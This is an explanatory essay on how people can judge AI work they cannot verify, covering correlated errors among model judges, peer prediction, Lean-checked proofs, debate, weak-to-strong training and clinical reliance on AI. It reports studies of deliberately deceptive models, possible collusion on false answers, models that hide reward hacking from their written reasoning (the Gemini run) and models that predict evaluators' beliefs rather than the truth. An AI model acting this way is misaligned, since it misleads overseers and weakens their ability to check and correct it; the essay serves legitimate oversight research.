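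Similar models also rate each other too highly. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded written answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula that reduced 50 countries to about three independent ones, the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited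 number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Combining the models' answers with the Dawid–Skene method gave the right answer 70.7% of the time, less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%).

The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli got a similar result (2.0 effective judges) on a test with definite answers, where the task was to choose the better of two responses.

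*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but without an answer key nobody could have known which one.

Shared errors are harder to measure in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 resolved questions, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). This is weak evidence of a common bias, because the models' errors on each question are all calculated from the same outcome, which alone raises the correlation. If half of all events happen and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with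 a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.92. Stronger evidence of a common bias is that all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

### What agreement can and can't show

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a panel in which everyone is right looks the same as one in which everyone is wrong. They also show that good independent advisers should disagree quite often. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there is still a 61% chance that at least two advisers will vote against it. Panels that disagree less than this may be sharing errors, although easy questions would also reduce disagreement.

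Some researchers try to correct for shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a method that allows the judges' errors to depend on one another. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes no assumption about how the errors are related, because language models learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways. Without such an assumption, the data yield only a range of possible answers.

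The range of possible accuracies can be very wide. Suppose two judges agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions. On each of the other 26%, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if they are both wrong whenever they agree, to 87%, if they are both right whenever they agree. Agreement alone doesn't show whether they are right, so researchers need outside information to narrow the range, such as how accurate the judges are on similar questions with known answers.

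### Scoring experts by how well they predict each other

*Peer prediction* also uses the answers of several experts, rewarding each expert for answers that help to predict what the others will say. In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds a rotation. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to expect anyone to say 4.

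Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. A third model, which can be small and weak, estimates the probability that one model will give a certain answer. It then reads another model's answer and estimates the probability again. The model whose answer it read gets the score

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

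Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model predicts 80% of models will answer 3 and 20% will answer 4. Given one model's answer of 3, it raises the probability that the next model will also answer 3 from 80% to 90%. Given an answer of 4 instead, it raises the probability of another 4 from 20% to 60%.

| Answer being scored | If the other model says 3 | If the other model says 4 |
|---|---|---|
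| **3** | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| **4** | −0.69 | 1.10 |

Suppose a model works out the answer 4 and has the same expectations as the small model. It then assigns a 60% chance to the other model also answering 4, so its average score for answering 4 is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or 0.38. Falsely answering 3 would average −0.37. The honest answer scores higher on average, even though most models answer 3, because the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than expected.

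Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same expectations, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher average score. If the models' expectations differ, this still holds approximately when the group is large and the expectations are a representative sample.

In experiments, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters and no access to the correct answers. Having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test, direct grading was worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to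 20 times the size of the grader, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the predicting model.

The deception in these experiments was deliberate, unlike a mistake shared by every model. In the example, suppose the model that worked out the answer 4 can also predict that 95% of the other models will answer 3. Answering 4 would now score −0.60 on average, and answering 3 would score 0.08. The model's predictions no longer match those of the small model, so the proof doesn't apply, and the method rewards the model for repeating the common error.

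Models could also earn high scores by coordinating on false answers. The proof covers only one model giving false answers on its own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research. In their slides, they suggest using a large and diverse group to make collusion harder and to encourage models to reveal information that no other model has, but they call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". It is also hard to make a group more diverse by adding models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than before.

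## Can people judge work they could not have done?

Models may agree because they all made the same mistake, so someone still has to examine the work itself. How well this works depends largely on whether the work breaks down into steps that a person or a computer can check, and it works best in mathematics.

### A proof that computers checked

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, released their proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

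The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and gotten the same result.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions that Lean's kernel has had a bug that affected soundness, the guarantee that no false proof gets through. The communities therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a proof, assuming standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

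*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checker runs. One independent checker checked the whole proof, which has 175,187 files, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Such checkers apply a short list of exact rules, so they are much less likely to share a mistake than language models that learned from the same text.

### The lines that people still have to read

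The checkers establish that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that someone must read to trust the result, only two of which state the hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the numbers at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In words, Mathlib's version is that every zero has a real part of ½, with exceptions for the negative even numbers (−2, −4 and so on) and for 1.

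The statement would be false without the first exception, because the zeta function is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built this part of the library, explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the first formal version did not include the exception for 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction involves dividing by zero there, and Lean defines the result of division by zero as 0, so the function ends up with an arbitrary value of about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, the first version would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. Two other mathematicians spotted the problem.

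Xena gives a simpler example with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural-looking way to state it in Lean is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A mistake that makes a theorem false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure shows that something is wrong. It is more dangerous to make the theorem too easy by mistake. Suppose someone wrote Fermat's Last Theorem with the condition that n is both greater than 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and every proof checker would accept a very short proof of it.

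Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the one-sentence statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Other theorems take far more reading to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To understand the formal statement, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof makes it very unlikely that the formal statement is false, but it is weaker evidence against a statement that is easier to prove than the real theorem.

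### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

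None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if someone had written the argument in Lean. Readers have to find the errors in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, and three withdrawals in one day are weak evidence of how many remain.

Lean code doesn't always show that a manuscript's main theorem is correct. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a manuscript "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

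A correct proof may also leave people without an explanation. Alpöge did not publish a version of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such a version would be about 60,000 pages long, much of it probably unnecessary. Five days after the release, another Anthropic employee posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines.

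De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people understanding they can share, so they don't count the AI's argument as a proof. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs. But someone relying on the result needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and this objection doesn't weaken the evidence that it is.

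### What a model has learned but nobody can check

No program can check a forecast or a diagnosis the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Developers can instead use scores from a model that imitates human judgement, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that these scores are only a proxy for what developers want.

In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a consequence of this, which he called "inaccessible information". *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates it with a world where people have machine learning but don't know Newton's laws. They train a network on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it learns to predict their future positions. Anyone can check the predictions by looking at the sky. But the network doesn't give them the laws of motion, even if something equivalent to those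 laws makes its predictions accurate.

Christiano calls information in a model accessible if people can check it themselves, or if training the model on things they can check also leads it to report that information correctly. People can check forecasts for next month, but forecasts for 2050 would be accessible only through such training, and Christiano did not know whether they are.

The problem gets worse if developers train a model to answer questions whose answers they can't check. Suppose a network has learned to predict pancreatic cancer from scans that look normal, and its developers also want it to report whether a tumour is already present. Nobody can supply the correct answers, so they reward answers that doctors find believable. The network could earn that reward either by reporting what it has detected in the scan or by predicting what a doctor would believe.

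Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why training might favour the second strategy. Suppose doctors supply 1,000 training answers and get 30 of them wrong. A model that always gave the correct answer would match 970 of them, while a model that perfectly predicted the doctors' beliefs would match all 1,000. Both models give the same answers wherever the doctors are right, so testers can't use those questions to tell them apart.

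The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show after different actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen, whatever is really happening. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the picture, but a person who sees only the predicted picture would approve the action. The center asks how to train the model to report the tampering.

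These arguments are about what training permits and don't show how often real models learn to say what evaluators would believe. That would be hard to measure on questions where the evaluators can't recognise a false answer.

### Non-experts supervise, then experts grade

Researchers can study the problem on tasks that are too hard for some people but not for everyone. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in a 2021 blog post, "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models". Rational Animations' *How to Align AI* (2025) explains that the design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

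For example, a model might translate from French better than people who speak no French but worse than professional translators. The people who speak no French try to get the best translations they can out of the model. They can question it, compare its answers or split the text into small pieces, but they can't ask a translator. Professional translators then grade the results. If the grades are good, the same methods might help experts supervise a model that is better than they are.

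Bowman and colleagues ran a basic version in 2022, using questions with known answers in place of the expert graders. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and others were about stories that the participants could not read in full. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The participants must therefore have caught some of the model's mistakes or steered it towards better answers. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how people would do with a model that has learned to give answers its supervisors will believe.

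### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Another way to study weak supervision is to replace the human supervisor with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the correct answers.

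Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling gets 90%. The student has then recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap between the small model and the ceiling. It would have recovered 0% if it did no better than the small model, and 100% if it matched the ceiling.

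A student can outperform its supervisor because it already has relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, they also tend to cancel out. For example, suppose the student treats nine cases as alike, and the supervisor has an independent 80% chance of labeling each one correctly. The majority of the nine labels will be right 98% of the time. But if the supervisor always misses heart attacks in women, the labels for those cases will all be wrong in the same way, and the student can easily learn the error.

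The results varied widely by task. When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on a set of language tasks. This required changing the training loss to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the labels. In predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap.

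Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the method might work less well with human supervisors and a superhuman model. Large models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. GPT-4's training text also probably contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, but no such examples exist for a task nobody can do.

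Two 2025 papers examined when weak supervision helps. Goel and colleagues, whose work on shared errors among models came up earlier, found that a strong model's gains from training on a weak model's labels depend heavily on differences in what the two models have learned. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li had strong models debate each example before a weak model labelled it. This improved both the weak model's labels and the strong model trained on them.

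### Debates before a judge who hasn't read the story

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks one. The method relies on the assumption that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. If so, a judge who could not have found the answer alone might still recognise which side has the better case.

Most experiments have used questions about stories that the debaters can read but the judge can't. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they choose. A common comparison is *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

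| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Michael and colleagues (2023), human debaters** | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| **Khan and colleagues (2024), AI debaters** | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| **Khan and colleagues (2024), AI debaters** | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

The gains in the last two rows look larger partly because they are measured against judges who know nothing about the story. Those judges can do little better than guess between two answers, so almost any honest information would help them. Consultancy is a fairer comparison because its judges also see quotations.

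Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, with language models as judges. Debate generally did better. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Debate therefore seems good at giving judges facts they lack, but the evidence that it helps them with reasoning too hard for them is much weaker.

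A debater can also hide a mistake in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is false, and the opponent is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step fails. If the opponent challenges five steps at random, the chance of hitting the false one is 2.5%. The judge will probably see all five challenges fail and believe the argument. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Recchia and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how serious it is.

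Recchia and colleagues describe another problem with debate, which matters more for medical predictors. A system may reach the right answer through patterns it can't put into words, and debate can then reward the answer that is easier to defend. On a scan that looks normal, the debater arguing against cancer can point to a healthy-looking pancreas. The debater arguing for cancer may have only a score computed from 40 texture measurements, which the judge can't interpret. That debater could be right far more often and still lose most debates.

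### AI-written critiques

A simpler kind of help is a critique, in which a model lists possible faults in an answer and a person decides which are real. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts when they could read a model's critiques. This is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how many flaws they still missed. If a summary had twenty flaws, finding six instead of four and finding eighteen instead of twelve would both be 50% gains.

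Researchers often score judges only on whether they accept good answers and reject bad ones. Recchia and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a judge can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a judge rejects a treatment plan that contains a dangerous dose, but only because the plan seems too short. The verdict is right, but the judge would also reject a short plan with the correct dose and might approve a long one with a dangerous dose.

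They therefore built a collection of worked solutions in which experts had marked the errors. It covers subjects such as surgery, American contract law, advanced mathematics and Lojban, an invented language. A model that reviews a solution gets one score for its verdict and another for identifying the same error as the expert. One part contains only arguments with the right verdict on a computer program but the wrong explanation of its fault.

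Building the answer key was difficult. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 solutions to medical exam questions as unambiguous enough to use. The researchers also had a language model decide whether a reviewer's description of an error matched the expert's, so the second score depends on another judge that can make mistakes.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a "helpful" model to give correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a "sneaky" one to give convincing wrong solutions, while a smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. According to Recchia and colleagues, the training made solutions easier to follow but slightly lowered their accuracy. A user who can't check the more accurate answers might reasonably prefer the clearer ones.

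### Somebody always knew the answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The researchers needed an answer key both to show that debate raised accuracy from 74% to 84% and to calculate the share of a performance gap recovered. The results therefore come from tasks within human ability, and applying them to tasks beyond it is an extrapolation.

The judges' disadvantage was also often artificial, because the story was hidden from them but they could easily understand a quotation from it. A radiologist who looks at the part of a scan that a network relied on may still see nothing unusual, and an economist judging a forecast for 2050 can't check records from that year. Experiments with hidden stories test whether people can judge well with limited information, which is easier than judging evidence they can't interpret.

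Researchers could narrow this gap by checking judgments against later outcomes. For instance, they could have models debate whether old scans show early cancer, have doctors judge the debates, and then score the doctors against the patients' later diagnoses. This would test judges on evidence they can't read for themselves, without anyone in the experiment needing to know the answers in advance. It would still work only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

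### When the AI argues better than any person

Human judges also have to cope with how persuasive AI systems have become. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A good argument for a true claim should persuade a judge. But persuasive skill makes the judge's approval less informative if it also works for false claims. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a judge accepts all the correct answers but catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 90 answers the judge accepts, 89% are correct. If the adviser argues so well that the judge catches only two wrong answers, the judge accepts 98, of which 82% are correct. That is barely better than the 80% people would get by accepting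 every answer.

Debate might help, because it gives the other side an equally persuasive advocate. In experiments by Khan et al. and by Kenton et al., judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. The judges in Khan's experiments could rely on quotations from a story that settled the question. But in a debate about the economy of 2050, both sides could quote real documents that don't settle the question, and the judge might choose the more persuasive speaker.

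## When is it reasonable to rely on an answer nobody can verify?

A doctor who gets a cancer warning about a normal-looking scan must decide whether to act on it without being able to check it. Some researchers think people should rely only on systems whose reasoning they can read. Others think a good track record is enough, even if nobody understands how the system works.

### Models that people can read

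Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should replace black boxes with interpretable models. A *black box* is a model whose calculations are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An *interpretable* model is one that people can follow from input to output, such as a scoring sheet that adds two points for being over 70 and three for a previous stroke. Rudin opposes the common compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain it.

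*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. Some results described earlier support that doubt. Logistic regression predicted civil wars about as well as complex models did, and four variables predicted children's school grades nearly as well as thousands. But nobody has written a scoring sheet that can identify a person's sex from an image of their retina.

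Readable models are most useful when people already know something about what good reasons for a prediction look like. For example, models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Doctors who could read the model would notice the problem, since they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

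REDMOD, the system that looks for pancreatic cancer on normal-looking scans, would be harder to judge by reading the model. If it just added up its 40 texture measurements using published weights, a doctor could check the arithmetic but wouldn't know whether a coarser texture should raise the estimated risk of cancer. Reading a model could still expose some faults. For example, anyone who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs to Epic's sepsis model could ask whether the doctors had already suspected an infection.

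### A record instead of a reason

Doctors often rely on results that nobody can explain. For nearly a century, they prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have also relied on wrong explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

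In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a black box if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism* and list four kinds of evidence for a system's reliability. The table applies these kinds of evidence to two tasks that no person can do.

| Evidence | Cancer on a normal-looking scan | An economy in 25 years |
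|---|---|---|
| **Comparison with known answers** | Old scans and later diagnoses | About six separate periods since 1875 |
| **Robustness: do results survive changes to the model?** | Testers can check today | Testers can check today |
| **History of use** | Grows as diagnoses arrive | The first results take 25 years |
| **Expert knowledge** | Doctors can judge the scan's quality but not the warning | Economists can reject impossible figures |

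The argument works fairly well for the scan but much less well for the economy. The main evidence available today for an economic forecast is its robustness, but a model can give the same wrong forecast under many small changes.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because a predictor's accuracy depends on local scanners, record-keeping and treatment, whereas aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse at some hospitals than at others. A predictor's track record is therefore good evidence only for patients and hospitals like those it covers.

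Durán and Jongsma don't think that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. In their example, a system warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. Two doctors can accept the same risk estimate and both want to be safe, yet one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

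### Why an explanation can mislead

An explanation of a single prediction can still leave a doctor guessing what the network responded to. A saliency map, one common type of explanation, can highlight the pancreas, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to a tumour, a harmless cyst or noise from the scanner. The doctor may assume that the network responded to whatever a doctor would have looked for.

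Another type of explanation uses a simple program that imitates the black box. If the simple program gives the same answer as the black box in 90% of cases, its explanation must be wrong for the other 10%. It may also be wrong for some of the 90%, because two programs can reach the same answer in different ways. If the simple program always matched the black box, the hospital could use it instead. Durán and Jongsma add that a program explaining a black box may itself be opaque, so doctors need a reason to trust the explanation.

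Explanations are more useful to developers who can test them, as researchers did when they swapped the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods against such criticisms.

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which is easier to read than a map, but this text can also leave out what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training caused this in a small run that was not part of any released model. The developers added a penalty to discourage *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, but they accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning as well.

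According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good measure of actual hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

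In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from a single small run. The same thing could happen to a medical or economic system if developers rewarded it for explanations that experts find acceptable.

### When doctors follow advice and when they don't

Even a good explanation helps only if people use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The doctors judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

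The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Doctors adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

These averages hide a large effect of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
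|---|---|---|
| **Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer** | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| **Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer** | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The citations were a useful guide overall, because CORA was right more often when they supported its answer. But most doctors gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have differed in other ways, such as being harder.

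*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

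In a trial of AI help for pathologists, far fewer readings got worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations, partly because the displayed prediction was wrong only 120 times. In 12 observations, the pathologist's reading got worse because they adopted an AI error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A low overall rate of harm can therefore reflect the system's accuracy more than people's ability to catch its mistakes.

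All these studies used tasks that doctors can do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check. If that also holds for tasks beyond human ability, people will defer even more on those tasks, where they are least able to find errors. The article also reports that explanations don't reliably prevent this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

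### Ranges with a stated coverage

*Conformal prediction* can show how far to trust a system without explaining how it works. It uses the system's past errors to put a range around each new prediction, and the user chooses how often the range should contain the true answer. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take n cases with known answers that the system did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the system's error on each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
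3. Multiply n + 1 by the desired coverage, round up, and take the error in that position.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the range.

Suppose a network estimates people's ages from retinal photographs, and its errors on nine patients are 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.2, 2.8, 3.6, 4.5, 6.1 and 9.8 years. For 80% coverage, the range extends on either side of the estimate by the eighth-smallest error (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 6.1 years. If the network estimates that a new patient is 60, the range is 53.9 to 66.1.

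The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This is true even if the network is poor, although its ranges will then be wide.

The guarantee holds on average across all patients, so it may not hold for each kind of patient. If one patient in five has eye disease, a 90% range could contain the truth for 95% of people with healthy eyes but only 70% of people with eye disease. Hospitals can calculate separate ranges for groups they know about, but they need enough past cases in each.

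High coverage also requires many cases. With nine patients, 95% coverage would need the tenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the method can't give a finite range. It would need at least 19 patients. For 25-year forecasts, the six separate periods since 1875 could support coverage of at most 6/7, or about 86%, and reaching that would require a range as wide as the largest past error.

Even that figure assumes that the next 25 years resemble a random draw from the same source as the earlier periods. Suppose an economist forecasts 4% unemployment and uses 39 calm months to set a 90% range of 3.6% to 4.4%. If a crisis then pushed unemployment to 14%, it would be almost ten points above the range, and including more calm months would not have helped.

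An adaptive version widens the ranges after a miss and narrows them after a success. Over a long series of forecasts, this can bring the coverage back to its target, but the first misses still happen when the crisis begins. It also needs outcomes to arrive regularly, so it can't correct a forecast for 2050 before 2050.

Fan and colleagues want medical simulators to have calibrated uncertainty for a patient's whole course, which is harder than giving a good range for each year. If ten yearly ranges each have 90% coverage and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten contain the true value is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

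Conformal prediction can't help with a question whose answer never appears, because there are no past errors to sort.

### Monitoring after release

Hospitals can find out whether conditions have changed by continuing to test a predictor after they start using it. They record each prediction with its date and the model's version, then compare it with the outcome once that is known.

Suppose a model gives each of a hospital's 1,000 patients a 10% risk of developing a disease within a year. If those estimates are accurate, the hospital should expect about 100 cases, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If 130 patients get the disease, the model is probably underestimating the risk. A clinic with 40 such patients would expect four cases with a standard deviation of 1.9, so it couldn't detect the same 30% excess in a year. Small clinics would need to combine their data or wait much longer.

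Early results can also mislead. A cancer may appear in the first year of a five-year forecast, but it takes all five years to confirm that a patient stayed free of cancer. If the hospital counted only the patients whose outcomes were settled after one year, almost all of them would have developed cancer or died. It should instead compare the first year's cases with the model's one-year forecasts for all patients.

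A hospital can notice some changes in its data before any outcomes arrive. For example, a new scanner may change the average brightness of its images overnight. This is a good reason to pause and test the predictor again, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse. Even when outcomes do arrive, measured accuracy may have fallen because doctors acted on the predictor's warnings and saved patients who would otherwise have died.

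A year of monitoring can reveal errors in the early predictions of a model's twenty-year disease forecast, but it can't confirm the later predictions.

### What the law requires

American law treats medical software differently depending on whether a doctor can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device, so it doesn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify for this exemption, the software must let the doctor "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the doctor does not rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but this requirement is in the statute itself.

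Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, which rules out REDMOD. A predictor like Delphi-2M uses diagnosis codes instead, but it would probably fail the review test. A doctor could read the list of diagnoses but not work out how the model's twelve layers calculated a risk from them.

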